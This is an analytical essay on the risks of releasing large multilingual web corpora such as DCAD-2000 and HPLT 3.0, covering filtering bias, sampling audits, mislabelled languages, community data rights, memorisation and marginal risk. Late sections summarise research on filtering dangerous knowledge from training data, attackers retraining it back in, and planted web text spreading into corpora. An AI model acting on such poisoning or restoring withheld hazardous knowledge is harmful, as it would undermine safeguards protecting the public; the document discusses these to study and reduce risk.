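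The method relies on most of a collection being good. If most of it is junk, the method treats junk as typical and keeps it. Shen and colleagues list 1.64 million documents in Linear A, an undeciphered script from ancient Crete. Practically all of these must be errors in identifying the script, yet the cleaning kept 1.37 million of them.

### Languages without a toxicity list or a perplexity model

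The method has less data to draw on in most small languages. Shen and colleagues took their toxic words from Toxicity-200, which covers about 200 languages, and from other public lists. Most of the languages also have no Wikipedia to train a perplexity model on, so all their documents get the default score of 500.

If all the documents in a language have the same perplexity, no split on perplexity can separate them. The toxicity score has the same problem in a language with no list of toxic words, because every document scores zero, even a page full of slurs. For perhaps 1,900 of the 2,282 languages, the detector therefore has at most seven useful numbers, and for most of those languages only six.

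The cleaning also removed a much larger share of documents in some scripts than in others. It removed about 7% of documents in the Latin alphabet, but 22% in Cherokee, 21% in N'Ko (used for several West African languages) and 28% in Vai (a script from Liberia). But Ol Chiki, the script of the Santali language in India, lost only 8%.

Many of the rejected documents may be junk that the software mistook for these scripts, but some may be good pages that look unusual next to the junk. The team's human readers checked only five large languages, so someone who reads Cherokee or Vai would have to look at the rejected documents to tell which are which.

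### Whose text blocklists remove

A strict word list can remove too much. For C4, an English corpus released in 2019, Google dropped every page that contained any of about 400 words from a public list of obscenities. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and others sorted 100,000 of the rejected pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mostly sexual. Others were about subjects such as medicine, law and politics.

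Dodge and others also estimated each page's dialect and found that the list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White American English. The list was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, although many of these pages were neither sexual nor offensive. The statistical model used to estimate dialect can be wrong about individual pages, but such errors are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

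Later dataset builders have relied more on statistical filters, which have similar problems. In 2024 Rachel Hong and others examined a filter used on CommonPool to keep images that match their captions. It excluded data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. The same year, Li Lucy and others ran ten filters on 10.3 million pages in which people or organisations described themselves. The quality filters favoured some topics over others, and the language filters missed English from some parts of the world.

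DCAD-2000's method is less strict than C4's because flagged words are only one of its measurements, and a single one isn't enough to remove a page. It could still reject a short leaflet on sexual health for having an unusually high share of flagged words, while keeping a harmful essay written in polite language. The native speakers who wrote BigScience's word lists could avoid such mistakes, but the lists covered only 13 languages.

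### Does size prevent an audit?

Shen and colleagues say they did not analyse their dataset in detail because of its size. Although nobody can read 46.72 terabytes of text, there are other ways to check it.

A program can scan an entire dataset for material with a recognisable pattern, such as passwords and phone numbers. Truffle Security used 20 servers to search 400 terabytes, more than eight times the size of DCAD-2000, for passwords. Shen and colleagues already had to process every document to clean the dataset, so they could have searched for passwords and phone numbers in the same pass.

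Builders can read a random sample to check for anything that requires human judgement. The HPLT team did this in 23 languages. Native or fluent speakers read between 50 and 1,000 documents per language, 348 on average, and marked pornography, unnatural text, leftover menus and text in the wrong language. Reading a few hundred documents was enough to discover that 2–4% of the Finnish documents were pornographic, which means between one and two million of the 49 million in HPLT 3.0.

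Samples are much less useful for rare problems. If a share *p* of all documents has some problem, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A reader who finds no examples can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/*n*. For 348 documents, that is 0.86%, which still allows for about 420,000 bad documents in Finnish:

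| Documents read without finding any | Highest plausible share | Possible number among 49 million | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1.5 million | Under 2 hours |
| 348 | 0.86% | 420,000 | 6 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150,000 | 17 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4,900 | 500 hours |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 49 | 50,000 hours |

A random sample of a thousand documents measures the share of pornography about as precisely in a corpus of ten billion documents as in one of ten million. The size of a corpus therefore doesn't justify leaving common problems unmeasured, though in a large corpus even a tiny share can affect many people. Reading a sample can't rule out rare material, such as a handful of medical records or the kind of child abuse images that led to the withdrawal of the image dataset LAION-5B.

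Builders can find more of the rare cases by running a keyword search and then checking the matches, as Hong and colleagues did with the résumés. Their search narrowed 12.8 million samples to 3,770, among which they confirmed 168 résumés, or about one in 76,000 of the original samples. If they had checked 348 random samples instead, the chance of seeing even one of these would have been about half a percent. Because this method finds only what the keywords match, it can confirm that a dataset has a problem but can't rule out problems in the remaining samples.

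A basic check of all 2,282 languages in DCAD-2000 would take longer but is possible. Reading 348 documents in each language, at one minute per document, would take about 13,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work for one person. Split among thousands of volunteers, it would take each of them less than a day. Finding the volunteers would be much harder, since some of these languages have few speakers, and even fewer who have heard of the dataset. A builder could at least begin with the hundred largest languages.

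The readers also need clear instructions. One of HPLT's Czech readers marked 34% of the documents as unnatural, and another marked only 1%. Readers can report only what they are asked to look for. HPLT's readers didn't mark personal data or hate speech, although they could have done so while they had the documents open.

The EDPB acknowledges that an organisation may struggle to determine what personal data a huge collection contains, and whose, but holds that the controller must still be able to show that it complies with the law. Builders can provide some evidence of this by sampling the data, publishing the results and fixing the problems they find.

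### Publishing what the filters removed

Several builders also publish the text they filtered out. FineWeb2 has a "removed" subset of documents for each language that its quality filters rejected. DCAD-2000's files also seem to include the rejected documents, roughly ten terabytes of them by the team's own statistics. The planned HPLT 4.0 would include close to 500 terabytes of unfiltered documents.

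There are good reasons to release the text that filters remove. Dodge and others could study C4's blocklist only because they had rebuilt a version of the corpus without it. A Cherokee speaker who wants to check whether DCAD-2000's cleaning removed good pages needs to see what it removed. As filters improve, researchers can also recover text that older ones rejected.

Builders who publish the text they rejected can't claim that their filtering protects people. If a page contains someone's medical history, moving it from a file called "keep" to one called "remove" makes little difference to that person. The filter may still help someone who trains a model on the "keep" files.

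Taken literally, the HPLT 4.0 plan to release all documents from before filtering would restore those with leaked passwords and remove the marks on personal data. It could also make pages from the Internet Archive's non-public crawls easier to get than they have been for years, since some disappeared from the web long ago.

Builders could avoid this by recording why they rejected each document. They could then publish text rejected for poor quality, such as too many repeated lines, and withhold text rejected for containing passwords, personal data or abuse. They could still publish counts of the withheld documents by language and reason, and let a few outside auditors read samples under an agreement. DCAD-2000's method makes it hard to separate documents by reason because it combines all its measures into a single anomaly score. However, each document's share of flagged words is still stored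 with it, so the team could withhold the rejected documents with the highest shares, at least in languages that have a flagged-word list.

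## What speakers of small languages gain and risk

Automatic screening works worst in small languages, but those languages are also the best reason to release a multilingual dataset. Many have no other text source this large, and without it their speakers may miss out on language technology.

If one English corpus disappeared, researchers would use another. Faroese has perhaps 70,000 speakers, and if nobody released web text in the language, a large company could still collect it but would have little commercial reason to. People who do have a reason, such as a teacher in Tórshavn who wants a spelling checker for her pupils, don't run web crawlers. Without Faroese tools, the pupils would dictate messages and question chatbots in Danish or English, and might use Faroese a little less each year. Releasing a dataset in twenty years wouldn't bring back speakers who had already switched.

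Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of the world's population couldn't use leading models in their native language. That is probably an exaggeration, since most people natively speak one of a few dozen languages, and the leading models handle many of these well. The claim would be more convincing if it were about most of the world's languages, which number more than 7,000.

### Evidence that the data helps

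Oepen and colleagues compared 57 of their small single-language HPLT models with two sizes of mT5, a Google model trained on about a hundred languages. The smaller mT5 has about twice as many parameters as an HPLT model, and the larger has about 13 billion.

One of the tests, MultiBLIMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50%.

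| Language | HPLT 3.0 model | Smaller mT5 | Larger mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faroese | 95.7% | 71.6% | 85.3% |
| Welsh | 89.3% | 78.1% | 86.1% |
| Icelandic | 94.0% | 87.3% | 91.1% |
| Basque | 97.4% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| Hebrew | 82.4% | 79.6% | 90.6% |
| German | 96.0% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| English | 94.2% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| Average of all tested languages | 93.5% | 86.8% | 91.4% |

Faroese, which isn't among the languages in mT5's training data, has the largest gain in the table. This supports the case for release, because the new text helped most where earlier builders had collected the least text. In English, French, German and Spanish, the larger mT5 still did better.

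On a second test, finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text, the HPLT models averaged 90.5 points and the smaller mT5 averaged 78.8. Some of this gap seems to come from faulty runs, since mT5 scored only 1.8 in Finnish and 4 in Luxembourgish. Without these two languages, the gap shrinks from about 12 points to about 9.

Oepen and colleagues also trained another type of model, whose benefit depends on the task. Their Northern Kurdish model scored 98.7% on the grammar test, compared with 84.2% for the better of two multilingual models. But their Icelandic model only tied with the best multilingual model at finding names, and their Tamil model was clearly worse at reducing words to their dictionary forms, scoring 80.3% against 89.7%. The team advises users to check the results for their own language and task.

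The smallest languages are missing from this evidence. Oepen and colleagues did not train these models for languages with fewer than about 250,000 documents, and most languages in DCAD-2000 have fewer than 100,000. Shen and colleagues tested their cleaning in nine languages, all with millions of speakers, and in Telugu it did no better than ordinary filtering. Their topic-sorting test found a gain in languages with little data, but the model still misclassified most of the texts.

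### Text under the wrong language

The data can help speakers only if it is in their language. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) was the first large check of this. Fifty-one volunteers read samples of up to 100 lines from 205 corpora, each the portion of one of five public datasets labelled as a particular language or language pair. In 87 of the corpora, less than half of the sample was usable, and in 15 none of it was.

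Most of the 87 corpora were collections of translated sentence pairs, where a bad translation also counted as an error. DCAD-2000 and HPLT 3.0 are more like the two single-language datasets in the audit, OSCAR and mC4. The volunteers checked 99 corpora in those two datasets and found that 20 were less than half usable. Much of the text labeled Hawaiian in mC4 was Twi, a language of Ghana.

Averages can hide such errors. In mC4, an average of 72% of the text was usable when every language counted equally, but 93% when languages were weighted by size, because the text in English and a few other large languages was nearly all usable. A builder who checks a random sample of the whole dataset will therefore see mostly good text.

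Kreutzer and colleagues warn of "representation washing", in which a long list of languages gives a false sense of progress. Bad data can also make a language seem harder to model than it is, so researchers may give up on it. Across 21 languages, they found that the scores of a translation model trained on similar data correlated more closely with the estimated number of good sentences than with the total number.

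Language identification has improved since then, but people who read samples of HPLT 3.0 in 2025 still found serious errors. The share of documents in the wrong language was 66–75% for Bosnian and 19–31% for Asturian (95% confidence intervals). For most of the other 21 languages, it was at most a few percent. Yoruba was the only African language they checked, so the results provide little evidence about the languages where errors are most likely.

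The Bosnian error occurred because HPLT's software had no label for Serbian in the Latin alphabet and classified most of that text as Bosnian. By the time the readers noticed, Oepen and colleagues had trained one Bosnian model on it. That model scored 92.2% on the grammar test, which uses the same sentences for Bosnian and Croatian, so a good test score doesn't prove that a label is right.

Mislabelled Bosnian or Serbian text may still be useful to speakers of both languages, since they understand each other easily, though many Bosnians would object to the label. Mixing Spanish into Asturian data does more practical harm, because a learner who relies on a model trained on the mixture could pick up Spanish words and grammar without realising it.

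Web addresses can reveal other likely errors. In HPLT 3.0's corpus of Rundi, the main language of Burundi, 28% of the documents come from Rwandan addresses and only 8% from Burundian ones. Rwanda's main language, Kinyarwanda, is so similar to Rundi that the software may well have labelled Kinyarwanda documents as Rundi.

### What "2,282 languages" counts

Shen and colleagues counted labels to get their figure of 2,282 languages. Of those labels, 279 have at least 100,000 documents each, and about 60 of the 279 begin with "und", the standard code for an undetermined language. These "und" labels include cuneiform, with 3.9 million documents, Egyptian hieroglyphs, with 1.1 million, and Linear A.

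These labels probably come from GlotLID. Penedo and colleagues explain that it has special labels for scripts it doesn't support, which keep text in those scripts from being assigned to a real language. DCAD-2000 seems to treat these labels as languages.

Some languages appear more than once because the upstream corpora used different codes for them. Estonian has 24.2 million documents under one code and 9.2 million under another. Swahili also has two codes, so copies of one Swahili news article could count towards two languages.

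Other entries contain hardly any text. The only label in the Limbu script, from Nepal and north-eastern India, has 59 documents. The label for the Yezidi script has about 34,000 documents, but by the team's count they average fewer than three tokens each.

The headline number of languages counts the labels that software assigned to at least some text. These labels can help a linguist find text in a rare language, and even a thousand genuine pages would help someone compiling a dictionary. But a language can be counted even if the text under its label is not in that language, is too scarce to train a model, or covers only one subject. A Bible has 1,189 chapters, so a website with one chapter per page could supply more than a thousand documents in a language that has nothing else online.

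### Bibles and machine translation

In up to 25 of HPLT 3.0's languages, more than half of the documents come from biblical websites:

| Language | Share of documents from biblical sites |
|---|---|
| Bemba | 100% |
| Tamasheq (Latin script) | 99% |
| Chokwe | 98% |
| Kamba | 98% |
| Sango | 93% |
| Dyula | 90% |
| Tumbuka | 90% |

Bible translations are useful for building translation systems because they were translated with care and can be matched verse by verse with other languages. But a model trained only on such text would learn the word for "prophet" and perhaps never see one for "vaccine" or "invoice". It would also misrepresent many speakers. Most speakers of Dyula and Tamasheq are Muslim, yet nearly all the text available in their languages comes from Christian websites.

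Machine-translated text causes a different problem, because it may not be anything a speaker would write. In 2024 Brian Thompson and others at Amazon found that a large share of web text in small languages consisted of machine translations, often of low-quality articles that existed in many languages. Kreutzer and colleagues had not measured machine translation and called this an important gap. HPLT's readers marked only the most obvious cases, which they included in a broader category of unnatural text.

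Many small-language corpora depend on Wikipedia, which also contains machine-translated text. In September 2025, Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* that volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40–60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. People who didn't speak Greenlandic had written almost all the articles in the Greenlandic edition, and its main editor asked for it to be closed.

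Clumsy translations on Wikipedia may also affect how builders clean other text. FineWeb2's filter settings and DCAD-2000's perplexity scores both depend partly on Wikipedia. If a language's Wikipedia is full of such translations, the filters may treat clumsy translation as normal and a fluent speaker's blog as unusual.

Machine translation can also be useful. Jiayi Wang and others reported in 2025 that a small model trained on English pages translated into nine languages did about as well on reasoning tests as open models trained on far more data. Oepen and colleagues released more than three trillion tokens of English text translated into 36 languages, all spoken in or near Europe. They call for more research on the ethical and legal risks, and for tests of language quality in particular, since a model can reason correctly in a language such as Welsh but still write it unnaturally.

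Dataset builders who deliberately translate text can publish the translations separately, as the HPLT team did, and let users decide whether to use them. Speakers have more to lose from unlabelled translations in a corpus presented as representative of how they write.

### Communities that want control

Some communities want to decide for themselves how others use data about them and their languages. The best-known statement of this position is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019:

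- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should benefit from the data.
- Authority to control: they should have a say in how others collect and use it.
- Responsibility: people who work with the data should explain how their work supports those communities.
- Ethics: the communities' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

The CARE principles are meant to complement FAIR, an earlier set of principles for making data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset builder can satisfy FAIR by putting well-documented files on a public server, but CARE also requires the builder to ask who benefits and who agreed.

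In New Zealand, the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga applies similar ideas to all data from or about Māori, including their language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, put these ideas into practice. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori speech for the broadcaster in ten days, and it used the recordings to build speech recognition.

Te Hiku Media wrote a licence for the recordings instead of publishing them. Under this Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, it looks after the data without claiming to own it. It grants access to organisations that respect Māori values, keep to what the speakers agreed to and pass any benefits back to Māori. Te Hiku Media argues that open release mainly helps those who already have money and computers, who could then sell the language back to its speakers.

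Two recent African licences are less restrictive. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), developed at the University of Pretoria, offers easier terms to users in African and other developing countries and expects users in richer countries to give something in return. The South African company Lelapa AI and others introduced the Esethu licence in 2025 with a collection of isiXhosa speech. It also favours African users. Companies outside Africa pay for commercial use, and the money funds more data collection.

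ODC-By and CC0 give a student in Lusaka and a technology company in California the same rights. The community licences are designed around the fact that the two can't make equal use of those rights. HPLT hopes to democratise language technology, but this depends on local people having the skills and computers to use the data, whereas Esethu's fees are meant to help pay for local work.

Web corpus builders can't simply adopt one of these licences, because they have no agreement with the speakers and no rights in the text to license. Te Hiku Media and the isiXhosa project, by contrast, worked with speakers who had agreed to take part. The principles behind the licences are still relevant, particularly when a corpus contains songs or ceremonies that a community restricts.

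One objection to community control is that nobody can speak for a whole language. Swahili has tens of millions of speakers in several countries, and no council could decide for all of them. Even in a small community, elders and young programmers may disagree. A government that dislikes a minority may also appoint that minority's official representatives. And a council's refusal could exclude a blogger who wants people everywhere to read her work.

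Disagreement among speakers is a good reason not to give one body a veto over every page in a language, but dataset builders should still consult them. Communities already make collective decisions about schools, broadcasting and place names despite their disagreements. A builder can ask several groups, take advice about labels and quality from any competent speaker, and give a community's objection most weight when it concerns shared or sacred material. For a personal blog, the blogger's wishes should count most.

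Another objection is that restrictions keep out the language's own developers. A Faroese student in Copenhagen may not know whom to ask for access, and a rule based on location could make an Igbo programmer in London pay while exempting a rich company in Lagos. Such restrictions affected researchers in the Masakhane network, who built translation systems for African languages using JW300, a collection of texts in hundreds of languages from the Jehovah's Witnesses website. They later learned that the website's terms prohibited this use and asked for permission, but the Jehovah's Witnesses refused.

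In that case, though, the restriction came from a religious publisher, not from the speakers. The community licences try to avoid the problem by making access easiest for local users, but someone still has to read applications and check who qualifies. If a small organisation takes six months to answer, the delay could harm a local developer as much as a refusal.

Open release seems reasonable for ordinary public text, such as news and official notices, if the labels are accurate. Community control makes more sense for recordings that people made for a particular purpose and for material that a community has always restricted. A builder who can't tell the two apart in a given language should ask someone who reads it.

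### What a builder can do for each language

Checking whether text is in the right language is quicker than reading whole documents for harmful content. Kreutzer and colleagues report that checking 100 lines took between two minutes and two hours, and that the slowest were people working carefully through a language they didn't know. In one dataset, non-speakers agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was acceptable. Checking 100 lines for each of the 279 largest labels in DCAD-2000, at two hours per label, would take about 560 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work. Non-speakers would catch Twi labelled as Hawaiian, but only someone who knows both languages well could separate Rundi from Kinyarwanda.

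Builders should leave out corpora that contain almost no text in the stated language, as Kreutzer and colleagues recommend. They can move the "undetermined" labels to a separate folder, merge duplicate codes, and count only real languages with a minimum amount of text in the headline total. They could also state how many of those languages a reader has checked. These changes would sharply reduce DCAD-2000's total without removing anything of value to its users.

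Stricter filtering can remove genuine text. When Kreutzer and colleagues applied better identification software to a Lingala corpus, the share of text in the right language rose from 8% to 80%, but half of the genuine Lingala was lost. For a language with so little text, it may be better to keep documents whose language is uncertain and label them as such. A dataset builder could list the software's two most likely languages for each document, or use a joint label such as "Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin or Serbian".

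Builders should consult speakers before release, while the files can still be changed. Where a few websites supply most of the text, builders can write to them and to a local language organisation, university or radio station. The letter should list the sites and ask whether the text is really in the language, whether any of it shouldn't circulate, and what users need to know. It should also be in a language the recipients read. A lack of reply isn't consent, and in that case builders should at least mark the corpus as unchecked.

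HPLT 3.0 comes with an interactive report for each language, with details such as the main websites and the most frequent phrases. Builders could add a short note for people who won't study the charts. The note for Bemba might explain that the project's readers didn't check the text and that almost all of it comes from biblical websites, so a model trained on it probably can't write a weather forecast or explain how to take a medicine.

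## Whether a derived dataset adds to or reduces risk

Shen and colleagues end their ethics statement by saying they believe DCAD-2000 poses no greater societal risk than existing multilingual datasets. Even if this is true, the release may have done harm, because the claim only compares one dataset with others. If a second factory opens on a river and discharges as much solvent as the first, it is no dirtier than the first, but the river now receives twice as much solvent.

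A builder's responsibility depends on whether releasing the dataset creates more or less risk than not releasing it. A dataset with serious faults can still reduce risk if it replaces a worse one. Including pages that were hard to get before can add risk, even in a very clean dataset.

### Measuring what a release adds

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what would exist without it. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) calls it the critical question about open models, which anyone can download and run. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk and, judging seven published studies of misuse against them, finds six incomplete.

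The team reached different conclusions in its own two examples. In early 2024, it judged that open models added little risk to the automated search for software security holes, because programs that do this existed long before open models and defenders use them too. Models have become far better at hacking since then. The team judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made these with Photoshop, but open image models let people with no skill make them of a particular person. A release can therefore add a lot of risk just by making an existing harm easier to carry out.

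The same steps work for a corpus if the builder takes one harm at a time. Suppose a fraudster wants to call speakers of a small language and talk to them in it:

| Step | Phone numbers in DCAD-2000 |
|---|---|
| Threat | A fraudster collects the phone numbers of people who speak the language |
| Existing risk | The numbers are in Common Crawl and often on the original pages, and he can also buy lists or use a directory |
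| Existing defences | Phone companies block known fraudsters, and site owners can take pages down |
| Added risk | The pages come sorted by language, some date from 2024, and some no longer exist on the web |
| Ease of new defences | Easy before release, by masking the numbers; very hard afterwards |
| Uncertainty | Nobody seems to have counted the numbers, and fraudsters may never think of looking in a corpus |

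The added risk from phone numbers is probably small, except when they come from pages that have disappeared from the web. The added risk from medical details or leaked passwords could be different, so one sentence about "societal risks" can't cover them all.

Kapoor and colleagues considered only deliberate misuse, but a corpus can wrong people even if nobody misuses it. A woman who described her illness in a support forum may object to an ordinary company training a chatbot on her post. For datasets, the first step should therefore include unintended harms.

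The result also depends on what the release is compared with. A team that could have published annotations without the text, or given access only to researchers, should compare open release with those options as well as with no release. Kapoor and colleagues suggest similar comparisons for models and warn against assuming that a restricted release is safe. They acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

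The 39.3% of DCAD-2000's documents that weren't yet in a cleaned corpus were already in Common Crawl's archive, and anyone with enough computing power could have extracted them. HPLT 3.0 may make more text newly available, because some of its Internet Archive pages may not be publicly available anywhere else.

### Whether filtered text makes safer models

Removing harmful text lowers the risk from models only if they behave better when trained without it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the effect depends on whether models learn facts or habits from the text.

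In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data keeps a model from learning particular facts. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without documents related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two technical terms from a list, about 8% of the total. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the subject but no worse on unrelated tests.

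The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens about the subject. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with the usual safeguards, which developers add after the main training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a web search.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical text from part of FineWeb, either as whole documents or as individual tokens. Their largest model handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation after document filtering, and one seven-thousandth after token filtering. Both methods worked better on larger models, and token filtering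 did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than document filtering did.

Toxic language seems to work differently. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained several versions of a model with a billion parameters. All of them saw the same clean web text, but the team added different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models more polite and scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100:

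| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity. The model trained on abusive text was more toxic at first but much easier to correct. Li and colleagues think it had learned to represent toxicity more distinctly, so they could suppress it with less damage to the model's other abilities. Strong steering still made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, and steering became less effective again when more than 10% of the training data came from 4chan.

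To explain the two results, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a model can't learn them if those documents are missing. Rudeness doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. This is a hypothesis, but other experiments fit it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than removing discussions of badly behaved ones did. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), an image generator trained without any unsafe pictures still produced unsafe ones 16.6% of the time. Further training on only safe pictures raised this to 25.3%.

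These results don't justify leaving toxic text unlabeled in a corpus. Li and colleagues could choose a share of 10% because they had the 4chan posts in a separate file. A corpus builder who labels toxic text lets model developers choose its share too. A better-behaved model also doesn't help people whom the original posts abuse by name.

Dangerous technical text may need the opposite treatment. O'Brien and colleagues believe that a lack of good material could become the main obstacle for an attacker trying to put the missing knowledge back into a model. The public test questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. A builder who filtered out such text and then published the rejected documents would have collected some of this material for the attacker.

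The DCAD-2000 cleaning targets unusual documents, so neither set of experiments is evidence that the cleaning makes models safer. Extending the *Deep Ignorance* method to hundreds of languages would also be difficult, because a list of English terms would presumably miss the same instructions in Czech.

### Duplicates and memorisation

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, which can expose private details. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) looked for copied passages in large amounts of text generated by models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The models produced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. A model trained on deduplicated text copied about one-twentieth as much as one trained on the original.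 The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports a tenfold difference from another experiment.

Merging corpora without deduplicating the result can undo some of the protection that each one had, because a model repeats a text more often when it has seen more copies of it. A 1,000-fold increase in repetition from one copy to ten implies that repetition grows with roughly the cube of the number of copies. If so, a model that saw three copies of a Swahili news article would repeat it about 27 times as often as a model that saw one.

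Slight differences between copies of a passage do little to reduce the risk that someone can detect that a model was trained on it. Shilov and Meeus (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, planted repeated passages in a model's training data and tested whether they could tell that the model had seen them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.90 for exact copies and 0.87 for copies with four tokens changed. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that well-known corpora such as FineWeb-Edu and RedPajama-v2 still contain near-duplicates after aggressive deduplication.

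For most languages, Oepen and colleagues searched for near-duplicates across crawls. On average, 73% of the text segments in each language are unique, up from 52% in the previous release. The change also reduced the number of languages in which at least a quarter of the documents come from Wikipedia, from more than 20 to seven.

A merged corpus can also reduce memorisation by being larger. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies, book passages and other texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, some once and others up to 256 times. Models trained on the larger corpus memorised the same passage less well. Models could also forget a passage that appeared only early in training.

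This dilution protects people who write in English much more than people who write in Basque. Oepen and colleagues had to repeat the text of smaller languages to train on 100 billion tokens. HPLT 3.0 has 3.2 billion tokens of Basque, so a model would train on each Basque document about 31 times. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the amount of copying. If that held for 31 passes, the model would copy more than 200 times as much as after one. The trend may not hold that far, but deduplicating a Basque corpus does little to reduce copying if the developer then repeats all of it.

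Deduplication can't protect people from someone who reads the files directly, since one remaining copy of a phone number is enough to expose it. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) points out that private material such as bank passwords and medical records needs to be removed separately.

### Other ways a release changes the risk

Documentation can lower risk by telling users what still needs checking. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developer removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal details before training. Careful users can therefore fix some of what a publisher missed, but they may not bother if the publisher says the cleaning is done. Shen and colleagues compare ten datasets in a table and mark only DCAD-2000 as "Training-Ready", meaning it needs no further cleaning.

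Making data easier to use provides much of a release's benefit, but it also adds to the risk. Models trained on DCAD-2000 did better in the team's tests than models trained on its separate sources. If those results attract more people who build spelling checkers, they will probably also attract some who build spam or surveillance tools.

Sharing a corpus could spare websites from repeated visits by crawlers. This benefit is probably small for derived datasets, because most users would otherwise have started from Common Crawl's archive, and downloading from it puts no load on the original websites.

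The new text in DCAD-2000 came from 21.54 terabytes of recent pages, where jobs and addresses are more likely to be current than on a page from 2013. Sorting text by language can also create a risk. Finding a few thousand pages in a persecuted minority's language among billions takes a lot of computing, but anyone can download a multilingual corpus with those pages already sorted. A government that spies on the minority may have its own means of finding the pages, but a local militia probably doesn't.

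Each new copy also makes a page harder to delete. Suppose each publisher has an 80% chance of removing a page on request. If three corpora contain the page, its author has a 51% chance of getting every copy removed, and with five the chance falls to 33%, even if she finds them all and writes to each publisher. The chance is lower still if a corpus doesn't record the page's web address, because its publisher may be unable to find the page. Merging corpora can also spread text that somebody planted on the web to make models misbehave.

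### How good a filter would have to be

Cleaning lowers the risk and new text raises it, so a simple calculation can show how much cleaning would be enough. Suppose that 1% of documents are harmful, both in the older corpora and in the new text. Of every 10,000 documents that went into DCAD-2000, 6,070 came from the older corpora and 3,930 were new to cleaned corpora:

- Harmful documents from the older corpora: 6,070 × 1% = 60.7
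- Harmful documents in the new text: 3,930 × 1% = 39.3
- Total before cleaning: 100
- Total after a filter that catches a share *f* of them: 100 × (1 − *f*)

The cleaned dataset has fewer harmful documents than its older sources only if 100 × (1 − *f*) is less than 60.7, which means the filter must catch more than 39.3% of the harmful documents. The assumed rate of 1% does not affect this threshold because it cancels out.

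Shen and colleagues' cleaning removed about 7.69% of all documents. If it removed harmful documents at the same rate as others, about 92 of every 100 would remain, leaving 52% more harmful documents than in the older sources. To bring the number down to that of the older sources, the filter would have to remove harmful documents at more than five times the average rate.

That is possible, but the team doesn't report testing it. Readers could test it by checking a few hundred kept and a few hundred rejected documents in each of several languages. At the break-even point, harmful documents would be nearly eight times as common among the rejected ones as among the kept ones.

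The assumption of equal rates is reasonable for most of the text, since the new pages went through the same pipeline as FineWeb2. If the new text has *r* times the older text's rate of harmful documents, and *n* is the share of documents that are new, the filter must catch more than *nr* / (1 − *n* + *nr*). This and other changes to the assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Share of harmful documents the filter must catch |
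|---|---|
| Equal rates in old and new text | More than 39.3% |
| New text has half the rate | More than 24.5% |
| New text has twice the rate | More than 56.4% |
| A quarter of the new documents are fresh copies of older pages, and each page counts once | More than 32.7% |
| Only the proportion of harmful documents matters, not their number | More than 7.69% |
| The older corpora stay online | 100%, just to avoid adding any |

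The proportion of harmful documents in a dataset affects developers who train a model on a fixed amount of text. Filtering lowers that proportion whenever it removes harmful documents at a higher rate than documents overall, so cleaning can easily improve models. But the total number of harmful documents affects the people mentioned in them, so the same release can make models safer and still expose more people.

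The last row is the most realistic measure of exposure, because FineWeb2, MaLA and FineWeb are all still available. Anyone can still get the 60.7 harmful documents, and DCAD-2000 adds any of the 39.3 new ones that the filter missed, or all 39.3 if the rejected documents are also online.

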